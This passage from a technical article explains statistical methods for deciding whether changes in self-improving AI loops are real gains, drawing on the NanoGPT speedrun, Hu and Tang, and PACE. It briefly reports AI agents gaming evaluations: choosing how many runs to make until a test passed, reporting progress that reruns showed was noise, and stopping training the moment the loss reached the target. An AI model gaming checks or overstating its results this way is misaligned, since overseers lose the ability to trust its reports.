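The same formula applies to training runs. With unpaired runs, the variance of a difference is 2σ², so detecting a gain of one standard deviation across seeds (σ) takes 2 × 6.18 = 12.4 runs of each version, which rounds up to 13. If the verifier has to estimate σ from those same runs, it needs 14 of each. A gain of half a standard deviation takes about 50 runs of each version. If the two versions shared seeds and their results had a correlation of 0.5, these numbers would halve, apart from a small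 allowance for estimating the spread.

Few loops have the time or money to do this for every change. In autoresearch, 26 five-minute runs take more than two hours, so a loop that now tests 100 changes a night would test about four. Giles Thomas trained a model at more than $50 a run, so testing one change to it this way would cost over $1,300 and take about 90 hours. Reusing the incumbent's 13 runs halves the number of runs needed for each later candidate, but if those 13 were unlucky as a group, the same error affects every later comparison.

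A loop can use fewer runs by giving each idea a short first test and running the full comparison only on ideas that pass. In Prime Intellect's runs, the stronger models tried borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed. They also discarded small gains that could not pass the test alone but might have passed in combination. Tests that may stop early can also save runs, but they need different thresholds from tests with a fixed number of runs.

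### Why many significant gains are still false

A 5% test accepts at most 5% of useless changes on average, but the share of accepted changes that are useless can be much higher. Suppose that 1,000 proposals include 100 real improvements and 900 useless changes. A test with 80% power would accept 80 of the improvements and 45 of the useless changes, so 36% of the 125 accepted changes would be useless.

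If π is the share of proposals that are truly better, the false share of accepted changes is

(1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + π × power].

The table applies this formula to three rules. Greedy acceptance and the 5% test use the same number of items, and the 1% test uses 62% more, which keeps its power at 80%.

| Proposals that are truly better | False share under greedy acceptance | Under a 5% test | Under a 1% test |
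|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 82% | 36% | 10% |
| 5% | 91% | 54% | 19% |
| 1% | 98% | 86% | 55% |

The proposer's quality therefore matters as much as the test's strictness. Hu and Tang found that, after a loop's first rewrite, between 4% and 39% of proposals improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. The table assumes that all the other proposals have no effect. If many of them do harm, fewer will pass the test, and false improvements will make up a smaller share of the accepted changes.

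Low power also makes accepted changes less trustworthy. If real improvements are only as large as one standard error, a 5% test accepts 26% of them. If one proposal in ten is a real improvement, 63% of the accepted changes are false. A verifier that takes fewer measurements but keeps its 5% threshold therefore misses more real improvements, and a larger share of the changes it accepts are false.

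### How large a gain is worth keeping

A statistically significant gain can also be too small to matter. With 620,000 items and a variance of 0.1, a 5% test has 80% power to detect a gain of a tenth of a point. Such a gain may not justify longer code, slower responses or the risk of breaking something that the score does not measure.

The verifier can set a minimum useful gain, δ₀, and test whether the true gain exceeds it by subtracting δ₀ from the measured gain before dividing by the standard error. This test is stricter than separately requiring a measured gain above δ₀ and a p-value below 0.05 against zero gain. A change with a true gain of exactly δ₀ will have a measured gain above δ₀ half the time, but it will pass the test against δ₀ only 5% of the time.

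Testing whether the gain exceeds a minimum δ₀ needs more items than testing whether it exceeds zero, because δ − δ₀ replaces the true gain δ in the sample-size formula. With a minimum of 1 point, detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80% power takes about 6,200 items, four times as many as a test against zero.

In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, people and their coding agents trained small models within ten minutes. According to contest documentation on Mintlify, a new record had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats (the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms), and entrants had to supply enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that this improvement was real. *Return to the Competition*, by an entrant called anthonymaio, describes renting a machine for $21.52 an hour and confirming an entry with three seeds. At that price, three ten-minute training runs cost about $11.

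OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, at times hundreds a day. OpenAI, the organiser, independently reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard and checked that it had beaten the record at the time of submission.

### The NanoGPT speedrun's rule for repeated runs

The NanoGPT speedrun has used a similar rule for longer. Contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics chips. The record time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.32 minutes after 84 records (Bakouch, 2026, *the era of (auto) research*).

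A late 2025 copy of the contest's public page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), requires contestants to supply enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their recipe's mean loss is no higher than 3.28. The rule does not fix the number of runs, and it exempts changes that speed up the program without changing the machine learning. A February 2025 copy, Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, includes the p < 0.01 threshold but not the exemption.

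This test uses a fixed target rather than the previous record. It guards against a recipe that trains too briefly and reaches 3.28 only with a lucky seed. The rule requires no significance test for the time saved and sets no minimum gain, although one record in August 2025 cut the time by only 0.3 seconds, from 2.817 to 2.812 minutes.

In Prime Intellect's version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time, an agent had to train each recipe eight times on seeds it could not change, and the mean loss had to be below 3.27859. The company puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand, which implies that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If the speedrun has similar noise, a recipe with a true mean loss of 3.279 needs about 17 runs for an 80% chance of passing at p < 0.01. One with a true mean of 3.278 needs only about five,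 plus a few more because the contestant must also estimate the standard deviation. A contestant can therefore reduce the number of runs needed by training slightly longer, but the record time will be slower.

Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs at eight because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the freedom to choose it. An agent that keeps adding runs until the p-value falls below the threshold gets many chances to pass. A drawback of the company's stricter check was that a baseline the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps passed only at 3,290.

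Verification is cheap in the timed contest because each training run is short. Eight runs of 1.43 minutes, plus about seven minutes to compile the program once, would cost about $7 at the price anthonymaio paid. The step-counting version takes more computing. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. At that average of 1.4 chip-hours a run, eight runs would take about 11 chip-hours.

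The exemption for speed-only changes caused a problem in 2025. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that a contestant's later tests put the mean loss of records 23 and 24 at 3.281, just above the target, and that records 22 and 25 very probably had the same fault. All four had skipped the loss test because their changes were not expected to affect learning. The maintainer, Keller Jordan, thinks the likely cause was his own edit to some numerical constants while re-timing an older record. He let all four records stand. The excess of 0.001 is smaller than the noise in one run, and detecting it with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 11 runs. A verifier that exempts "safe" changes from testing can miss a fault introduced by a different edit.

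### What agents have contributed to the speedrun

In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the speedrun's first 77 records by the originality of their ideas. Four were credited jointly to an AI agent and a human. METR considers all four to be real improvements but rates them shallow to moderate, and says recent human records look similar. One of the agents, Station, found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR relied on the contest's history and code, and reports no new runs to confirm the gains.

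*Aster* (2026) reports three of the four gains as 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The largest of these, Aster's own, cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. That record and the one by Locus, another agent, came from faster low-level routines, which the late-2025 rules exempt from the loss test. The public history also omits the agents' failed attempts, their computing costs and the amount of human direction. Nobody can calculate how many records luck alone would have produced without knowing the number of attempts.

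In July, METR (2026) reported on six agents that started from record 78 with budgets of up to $10,000 each. The agents were told to explore with few runs and confirm promising changes with eight. METR then ran every solution that an agent had reported as progress at least 40 more times, and found that noise had inflated the agents' own progress curves. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had recorded improvements, but their final programs were no faster than the baseline. The two best models still showed gains in the reruns, of about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

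Not all of the confirmed gains were worth keeping. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas fit to merge, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change kept training past the end of the planned schedule and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. It cut the time by about 0.55%, but the maintainer considered it too brittle.

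## Correct for choosing the best of several candidates

Many loops ask the proposer for several candidates, score them all and keep the best. This favours candidates that scored too high by luck, so the winner's score is biased upwards even if each measurement is fair. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Keeping the best candidate also raises the false-positive rate of significance tests. If four useless candidates have independent errors, the best of them passes a 5% test about 19% of the time.

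### How far the best score overstates the truth

Hu and Tang model each candidate's measured gain as a sum of three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

True gains vary between candidates around a mean μ, with standard deviation *s*. Candidates in the same generation also share an error, because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happened to do badly on those items, every candidate looks better than it is. Each candidate also has its own error. The model assumes that the true gain and the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, and that the items are fresh.

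The two errors have variances *e*²(shared) and *e*²(own), which add up to *e*² = *v*/*n*. The verifier separates them by comparing candidates, because the shared error cancels out of the difference between any two. Half the variance of that difference, averaged over pairs, is *e*²(own). In Hu and Tang's runs, *e*²(own) was about 44% to 60% of *e*².

The shared error can't change which candidate comes first. The ranking depends only on true gain plus own error, which has standard deviation σ = √(*s*² + *e*²(own)) across candidates. The best of *K* candidates therefore leads the group's average by κσ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates). The real part of that lead is the fraction

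*h* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²(own)),

which is the share of the variance between candidates that comes from true differences. The winner's score is therefore too high by (1 − *h*)κσ on average. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage will reappear in their offspring.

This is the bias before the verifier decides whether to accept the winner. Requiring a positive measured gain adds more bias, because the winner is more likely to meet that requirement in generations where the incumbent scored low by chance.

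### Shrinking four scores

Suppose that the average proposal does harm (μ = −2) and that true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose the shared and own errors each have a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what 32 items give when *v* is 0.1. Then σ is 5 and *h* is 9/25, or 0.36. The highest-scoring of four candidates leads the average by 5.1 points, of which 3.3 are luck.

In one generation, the four candidates might have measured gains of +7, +3, −1 and −5. Their average is +1, so the winner leads by 6 points, and multiplying that lead by 0.36 leaves 2.2. The average is also 3 points above μ, which is −2, mostly because of the shared error. The fraction of that excess that is real is *s*²/(σ² + *K* × *e*²(shared)) = 9/89, which leaves 0.3 points. The best estimate of the winner's true gain is therefore −2 + 2.2 + 0.3, or about half a point.

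| Measured gain | Estimated true gain |
|---|---|
| +7 | +0.5 |
| +3 | −1.0 |
| −1 | −2.4 |
| −5 | −3.9 |

To maximize expected improvement, the verifier should accept the first candidate but record a gain of 0.5 points, not 7. The decision depends on the proposer's record as well as the scores, because if μ were −3, the estimate would be −0.4 and the verifier should reject all four candidates.

### When greedy acceptance is the best rule

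Hu and Tang prove that, if the model's parameters are known, the best rule for a single step is to accept the candidate with the highest estimated true gain, provided that the estimate is above zero. With one candidate, or with several whose errors are independent, this amounts to requiring a measured gain above

−μ × *e*²/*s*².

With the numbers above, a single candidate would need a measured gain of 2 × 32/9, or 7.1 points, to be accepted. As long as there is some noise and some real variation, the threshold is zero only if μ is zero. Greedy acceptance is therefore the best rule only for a proposer whose changes neither help nor hurt on average. If the changes help on average, the threshold is negative, and the verifier should accept some candidates that scored slightly worse than the incumbent.

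A 5% significance test would require a gain of 9.3 points here, regardless of the proposer's record. Using four times as many test items would halve that requirement but cut the Bayes threshold to a quarter of its value. A fixed significance level can therefore be too lenient with a small test set and too strict with a large one.

If all candidates are equally harmful, so that *s* is zero, the verifier should reject everything. If every candidate is truly 2 points worse and the errors are as before, greedy acceptance still accepts a candidate in about two thirds of generations and loses an average of 1.3 points per generation. With one candidate per generation instead of four, it would accept 36% of the time.

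### What 600 held-out items revealed about proposals

To measure μ and *s*, Hu and Tang ran loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, and scored every candidate on 600 items not used for selection. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on it. Later rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting, and only 4% to 39% of them were improvements. Larger or newer models did little better at rewriting.

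The table gives five of the settings after the first generation. The values in the last two columns are only rough guides, because they come from the threshold formula for a single candidate and an assumed *v* of 0.1 throughout.

| Model and task | Rewrites that improved | Mean effect μ | Spread *s* | Threshold with 16 items | Threshold with 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 8% | −13.5 | 7.1 | 17 points | 1.0 point |
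| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 15% | −7.2 | 7.1 | 9 points | 0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 39% | −2.3 | 7.5 | 3 points | 0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Banking77 | 38% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 35 points | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 20% | −1.0 | 0.9 | 77 points | 4.8 points |

The Banking77 rows have the highest thresholds even though the average rewrite there did little harm. The rewrites differed so little from one another that a large measured gain on 16 items would almost certainly be luck. No threshold will let a loop find improvements this small, so it needs more test items or a proposer that produces more varied rewrites.

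### Where the model fits and where it fails

Hu and Tang tested the predicted winner's curse by randomly splitting the 600 items, choosing each generation's winner on one part and rescoring it on the other. With 16 selection items, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the average candidate. Across nine settings and test sizes from eight to 256 items, the model's prediction of this fraction was off by 0.064 on average. Replacing the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects reduced this error to 0.034. The bell curve overstated how much of the lead was real when a few rewrites failed catastrophically, probably because those failures increase *s* without making the leading candidates differ more from one another.

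The model's predictions were also accurate on average in loops that selected on only 16 items. Measured gains for candidates accepted in the first generation were 9.1 points too high, against a prediction of 9.0. Predictions for individual settings were much less accurate. The overstatement was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9 on TREC with the smallest model, and 12.9 against 7.0 on Banking77, though each setting had only four to six accepted candidates. When a candidate replaced an incumbent that the loop had chosen on the same items, the overstatement was 5.2 points against a predicted 9.7, probably because the incumbent's own lucky score counted against its challengers. The model for fresh items leaves out this effect.

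### Estimating the correction from the loop's own records

A loop can estimate *h* without held-out data. In the four-candidate example, the measured gains have a variance of 26.7. Subtracting the own-error variance of 16 leaves 10.7 for true differences, so *h* is about 10.7/26.7, or 0.40, which is close to the true 0.36. Four scores usually give a worse estimate, so Hu and Tang pool the scores from all generations so far. With 16 items, using the pooled estimate reduced the average error in the winners' leads from 5.0 points to 0.6. A single run's estimate of *h* was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. The correction also doesn't remove the shared error.

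Estimating μ as well is riskier. In one early test, a loop's estimate of *s* fell to zero after two generations while its estimate of μ was still positive. The rule then treated every proposal as an improvement and accepted candidates that had scored worse than the incumbent. The loop's true gain fell from 18.4 points to 5.8. Hu and Tang then also required the measured gain to be positive. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar weakness in online experiments at Meta, where such corrections depend heavily on the assumed distribution of true effects.

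With μ and *s* taken from separate pilot runs, the Bayes rule helped in isolated decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayes rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Of the candidates it accepted, 59% were harmful, about the same share as under greedy acceptance. With 128 items, its advantage shrank to 0.08 points, and over whole runs on reused items it did not beat greedy acceptance. A pilot with another model on the same task was still useful, but with a pilot on another task, the rule did no better than an ordinary 5% test.

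### Measure the finalists and the incumbent again

Re-measuring the winner needs no assumptions about μ or *s*. The new score is free of the winner's curse as long as it comes from fresh measurements and the verifier does not average it with the score used to select the winner.

*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) shows how large the correction can be in evolutionary searches over small code-writing pipelines. Each search scored each pipeline once on a sample of 25 problems. The best pipeline from one search solved 22 of them, or 88%, but averaged only 57% over five runs on the full set of 164. An easy sample may explain part of that gap. The best pipeline from another search solved only 21 problems in its sample but averaged 60% on the full set.

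McAndrews also compared single runs on all 164 problems with five-run averages for four configurations, and the averages were 5% to 7% lower. The strongest pipeline solved 106 problems in its single run but averaged 98.2. McAndrews attributes such drops to searches that select lucky pipelines. That can't fully explain them, because one of the four configurations was a plain model that the search had not chosen, and it fell from 82 to 76.6. A single unselected run should be as likely to land below its average as above it, yet all four runs landed about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above their averages. Some unrecorded selection or a change in the setup probably contributed.

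Choosing again among the finalists brings back some of the bias. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent reinforcement-learning algorithms, screens candidates with short training runs on one and then two seeds. It then runs the best five for a million steps on three seeds each and reports the one with the highest final score. If the five were equally good, that score would be too high on average by 1.16/√3, or about 0.67, of the standard deviation of a single run. Rerunning only the winner and reporting its new score would give an unbiased figure.

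Re-measuring the incumbent removes its lucky score, which may be blocking real improvements. But with a greedy rule, it also makes useless and harmful changes easier to accept. Hu and Tang tried drawing new test items in every generation, which re-measures the incumbent each time. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 without the new items. The harmful share of accepted changes rose from 25% to 39%, and the final true gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This was one exploratory setting, and the fresh-item runs also had fewer valid candidates per generation, but the result suggests that a verifier should adopt a stricter acceptance rule when it starts re-measuring its incumbent.

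### Spend more tests on promising candidates

A loop with 256 evaluations per generation can test many candidates on a few items each, or fewer candidates on more items. With the same *s* and own error as in the four-candidate example, the winner's true lead over the average candidate would be 2.5 points for 16 candidates on 16 items each, 2.6 for eight on 32, 2.2 for four on 64, and 1.4 for two on 128. The split matters little unless there are very few candidates. Hu and Tang's trials of different splits were too small to show which was best.

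Staged testing avoids a fixed split by giving each candidate a short test first and testing it further only if it does well. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for a coding agent that edits its own code while the underlying language model stays fixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, each new agent first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. It continues to a total of 200 only if it has solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two so far. The 40% threshold is a rule of thumb based on the noise in early runs. At that success rate, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points with 60 tasks and 3.5 with 200. The final score includes the 60 tasks used to select the agent, so 30% of any luck on them remains. Reporting only the score on the 140 new tasks would remove that luck.

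Very short first stages miss good candidates. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, an agent had to solve more than four of 10 tasks to reach the 50-task stage. An agent that truly solves 30% of such tasks has only a 15% chance of reaching it. The winner's curse also affected the final choice. The best agent raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both, so the 50 tasks don't seem to have been easier.

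*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) evolves agents on only 10 Polyglot tasks. Agents that solve over 40% of them are then tested on 50 tasks not used in the evolution.

### Keep an archive instead of one winner

The Darwin Gödel Machine also limits the damage from a wrong decision by archiving every agent that runs and can still edit code. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring when choosing which to modify next, but any agent in the archive can be chosen. A lucky agent therefore gets more offspring than its ability justifies but doesn't replace its rivals, and an unlucky one can still be chosen later. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents and that greedy acceptance would have rejected.

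Zhang and colleagues report that their loop did better with the archive than without it. But the version without the archive always built on the latest working agent, even if its score had fallen, so the experiment does not show that an archive beats greedy acceptance. Picking the best of 80 agents is also subject to the winner's curse, with or without an archive.

### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses what to test

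The Darwin Gödel Machine immediately tests each new agent on a batch of tasks, and finishes the batch even if the agent fails the first nine. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) instead run one agent on one task at a time, deciding what to do next after each run.

The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test. It draws a random success rate for each agent from a distribution that reflects the agent's results so far, then tests the agent with the highest draw. With *a* successes and *b* failures, the basic distribution is Beta(1 + *a*, 1 + *b*), which narrows as results accumulate. For example, an agent with three successes in four tests would draw a higher rate than one with 30 in 50 about two thirds of the time. If the first agent then failed four more tests, it would draw the higher rate only about one time in eight. Overestimates from lucky early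 results therefore tend to be corrected by further testing, while underestimates are harder to correct because those agents get fewer tests. As the budget runs out, the system narrows all the distributions further to concentrate testing on the leading agents.

It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents with an average of 14 or 15 tests each. To choose which agent to modify, it pools the results of each agent and all its descendants (its clade) and applies Thompson sampling to the totals. This is meant to find agents that lead to good successors, even if their own scores are modest.

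It makes the final choice by comparing a percentile of each agent's distribution rather than the raw success rate. At a low percentile, such as the 5th, the agent with three successes in four tests would get 0.34 and the one with 30 in 50 would get 0.48, so an agent would not be chosen because of a few lucky results.

This flexibility means that different agents may attempt different tasks, which makes comparing them much less precise than a paired comparison. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same way of allocating tests but gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed. Agents then have more tasks in common, but a success rate on those harder tasks no longer estimates performance on the whole benchmark.

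With 800 tests on a 60-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7%, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. That two-task difference is far too small to show that one method finds better agents. The difference in computing time was clearer, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231, though it was partly due to running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, Wang and colleagues raised the agent's success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the same agent solved 40.1%, against 34.8% for its starting version.

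## Stop a comparison early without accepting more noise

A verifier that fixes the number of items in advance often runs more than it needs. If the candidate wins the first 15 discordant pairs, the remaining items are unlikely to change the decision, so stopping there saves time. But a verifier that checks the results repeatedly and stops when they are good is more likely to pass a candidate by chance. Sequential tests account for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would.

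### How repeated checks inflate the error rate

Suppose a verifier runs McNemar's exact test after every discordant pair and accepts the candidate as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. A useless candidate has a 1/32 chance of winning the first 5 pairs and passing immediately. Otherwise, it can still pass with 7 wins out of 8, 9 out of 11, 10 out of 13, 12 out of 16 or 13 out of 18. The probabilities of first passing at each of these points add up to a 9.9% chance of acceptance within 20 pairs. A single test after the 20th pair would accept the candidate only 2.1% of the time.

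Less frequent checks also inflate the error. With large samples, a one-sided 5% test accepts a useless candidate about 8% of the time with two equally spaced checks, 13% with five and 17% with ten. The rate keeps rising toward 100% as checks are added, so a verifier that could test forever would eventually accept every useless candidate. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) points out that such an interval's stated coverage holds only at a sample size chosen beforehand.

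### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed a solution in the 1940s. His test compares two specific hypotheses by calculating, after each result, how many times as probable the data so far are under one as under the other. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the candidate wins 50% of discordant pairs, and the alternative that it wins 75%. A win is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as probable under the alternative, and a loss is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as probable. The verifier starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for each win and 0.5 for each loss.

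The test accepts the candidate when this likelihood ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and rejects it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the allowed rate of false acceptance and β is the allowed rate of rejecting a candidate that really wins 75% of the time. With both rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19, so the test accepts a candidate that wins its first eight comparisons and rejects one that loses its first five.

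The upper limit controls false acceptances because every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at least 19 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. The total probability of acceptance is therefore also at least 19 times as high under the alternative. Since that probability is about 95% under the alternative, it is at most about 5% under the null.

If either hypothesis is true, this test needs a little over 20 discordant pairs on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 40. A single comparison using this test can take much longer, especially if the true share of wins lies between the two hypothesized values.

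### The e-process as a bet

An e-process replaces the likelihood ratio with a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets at even odds that the candidate will win the next discordant pair. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is fair or unfavourable and the gambler is unlikely to get rich, so great wealth is evidence that the candidate is better. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to build tests that remain valid whenever the analyst stops and for whatever reason.

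If the gambler bets a fraction λ of the current wealth, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. The gambler may change λ from one pair to the next but must set it before seeing the result. The verifier accepts the candidate when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

Ville's inequality guarantees that a useless candidate gets there at most 5% of the time. The proof has four steps:

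1. Imagine many runs of the game with useless candidates. Every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average wealth across runs never rises above 1.
2. Let each gambler stop for good on reaching 20. Stopped gamblers make no more bets, so the average still can't exceed 1.
3. After any number of pairs, the stopped gamblers hold at least 20 each, and the others hold at least zero.
4. If a share *f* of runs has reached 20, the average wealth is therefore at least 20*f*. Since the average is at most 1, *f* is at most 1/20.

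The proof doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so the limit holds however long the game lasts. The verifier can check after every pair because the 5% limit applies to the chance that wealth ever reaches 20. It can also report a p-value, equal to 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, and then continue. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that the theorem does not by itself permit changes to the rest of the experiment or to the betting scheme.

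The third step requires that wealth never becomes negative. This is easy to get wrong when outcomes are partial scores instead of wins and losses. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* reports fixing code that had allowed bets large enough to make wealth negative.

### How PACE decides whether to accept a change

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applied this test to a self-improving loop that edits a language model's instructions. PACE stands for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation. For each candidate, it works as follows:

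1. Set the wealth to 1.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same item.
3. If both are right or both are wrong, go to the next item.
4. If only the candidate is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, halve it.
5. Accept the candidate if the wealth reaches 20, and reject it if the items run out first.

These are the same multipliers as in the example of Wald's test, because betting half the wealth amounts to testing 75% against 50%. Unlike Wald's test, PACE has no lower limit, so a candidate with an early run of losses stays in the test until the last item.

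Seven straight wins raise the wealth to 17.1 and eight raise it to 25.6, so acceptance takes at least eight discordant pairs. Each loss raises the number of wins needed by about 1.7.

| Losses | Wins needed to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |

A candidate with 15 wins and five losses passes McNemar's test with a p-value of 0.021 but would finish with a wealth of only 13.7. PACE would accept it only if enough of the wins came early.

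Small gains are a bigger problem. If the candidate wins a share *p* of discordant pairs, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

*p* ln 1.5 + (1 − *p*) ln 0.5

per pair. This is positive only if *p* exceeds ln 2/ln 3, or about 63%. Below that, the wealth tends to shrink as evidence accumulates, even though the candidate is truly better. If the two versions disagree on 10% of items, a 63% share of wins corresponds to a gain of 2.6 percentage points. A candidate with a 2-point gain wins 60% of discordant pairs, and applying Ville's inequality to a suitable power of the wealth shows that PACE would accept it less than half the time, even with unlimited items.

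*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that a valid e-process can have no power. For example, if the gambler never bets, the verifier accepts no changes, including real improvements.

### Smaller bets, adaptive bets and mixtures

The wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler bets a fraction 2*p* − 1 of it each time, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. This is 20% for a candidate that wins 60% of discordant pairs and 50% for one that wins 75%. The verifier doesn't know *p*, but it can divide the initial wealth among several gamblers who bet different fractions and add up their wealth. The total is still an e-process, because a sum of fair games is fair. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) uses such a mixture over a grid of bet sizes to decide when a language model can stop generating.

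The table gives the approximate average number of discordant pairs needed to reach a total wealth of 20. Each entry is the logarithm of the required wealth divided by the average growth per pair. In the last column, the initial wealth is split equally among the three bets. The calculation there assumes that the best bet must grow 60-fold to reach 20 by itself, which slightly overstates the number of pairs.

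| Share of discordant pairs won | Bet 10% | Bet 20% | Bet 50% | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 600 | wealth does not grow | wealth shrinks | 820 |
| 60% | 200 | 150 | wealth shrinks | 200 |
| 65% | 120 | 74 | 140 | 100 |
| 75% | 66 | 37 | 23 | 31 |
| 90% | 40 | 21 | 10 | 14 |

The mixture takes about 35% longer than the best of its three bets, which seems worthwhile for detecting both large and small gains. But if the versions disagree on 10% of items, getting 200 discordant pairs requires about 2,000 items. With only 40 items, the test can't detect small gains, whichever bets it uses.

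Another option is to set the size of each bet from earlier results. In some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang used a rule that amounts to betting (wins − losses)/(wins + losses), with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one half. After 12 wins and 8 losses, the next bet would be 20%. Early bets under such a rule are poor because they are based on few results.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach and proposes stopping an evaluation once the posterior distribution is precise enough, because the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. However, this property does not limit how often the verifier accepts useless candidates. A Bayes factor stays valid under any stopping rule only for certain priors and hypotheses, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform. It does stay valid in the simple comparison here. A mixture of bets is also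 a Bayes factor against a 50% win rate, with the initial shares of wealth as the prior.

All these methods need the items in random order. If a benchmark starts with arithmetic and a candidate is better at arithmetic but worse at everything else, an early-stopping test may accept it before reaching the other subjects. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that inspect_ai, a framework for running evaluations, can shuffle items but doesn't do so by default.

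Stopping early also exaggerates the measured gain, because the test is most likely to stop just after a lucky streak. A candidate that PACE accepts after eight straight wins has a measured win rate of 100%. The verifier can instead report a range for the true gain, called a confidence sequence. To compute it, the verifier runs a separate e-process against every possible value of the gain and keeps the values whose e-process still has wealth below 20. With at least 95% probability, the range contains the true gain at every check. Hsu and Shekhar use confidence sequences to measure a model's accuracy with few questions, choosing the most informative ones, but they found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better.

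### What PACE accepted in experiments

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K's school math problems. A separate language model proposed one change to the instructions per round. The acceptance rule reused the same 40 items, and 120 other items measured the true effect of each accepted change.

In the first experiment, the initial instructions contained a deliberately harmful line, and removing it would bring a large gain. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance kept an average of 3.4 changes per run, of which 42% were false and 33% harmful. PACE kept only the removal of the harmful line. Both methods gained 57 percentage points, so the extra changes did no net damage. With the 3-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance gained an average of 54 points with a standard deviation of 30 between runs, while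 PACE gained 74 with a standard deviation of 4.

These gains are so large that almost any test would detect them. An ordinary paired test on all 40 items did exactly as well as PACE. PACE's advantage was scoring about 18% fewer items than greedy acceptance. It could have scored even fewer by rejecting a candidate as soon as the wealth could not reach 20 even if the candidate won every remaining item. Rejecting early this way can't increase false acceptances.

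ZayxShawn also used a milder harmful line, which left about 18 points to gain. PACE gained 14 points. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it kept were harmful. On 40 items, an 18-point gain produces only about seven more wins than losses, and PACE needs at least eight more to accept a change. PACE's successes therefore probably depended on favourable results or on the proposer suggesting the same fix more than once.

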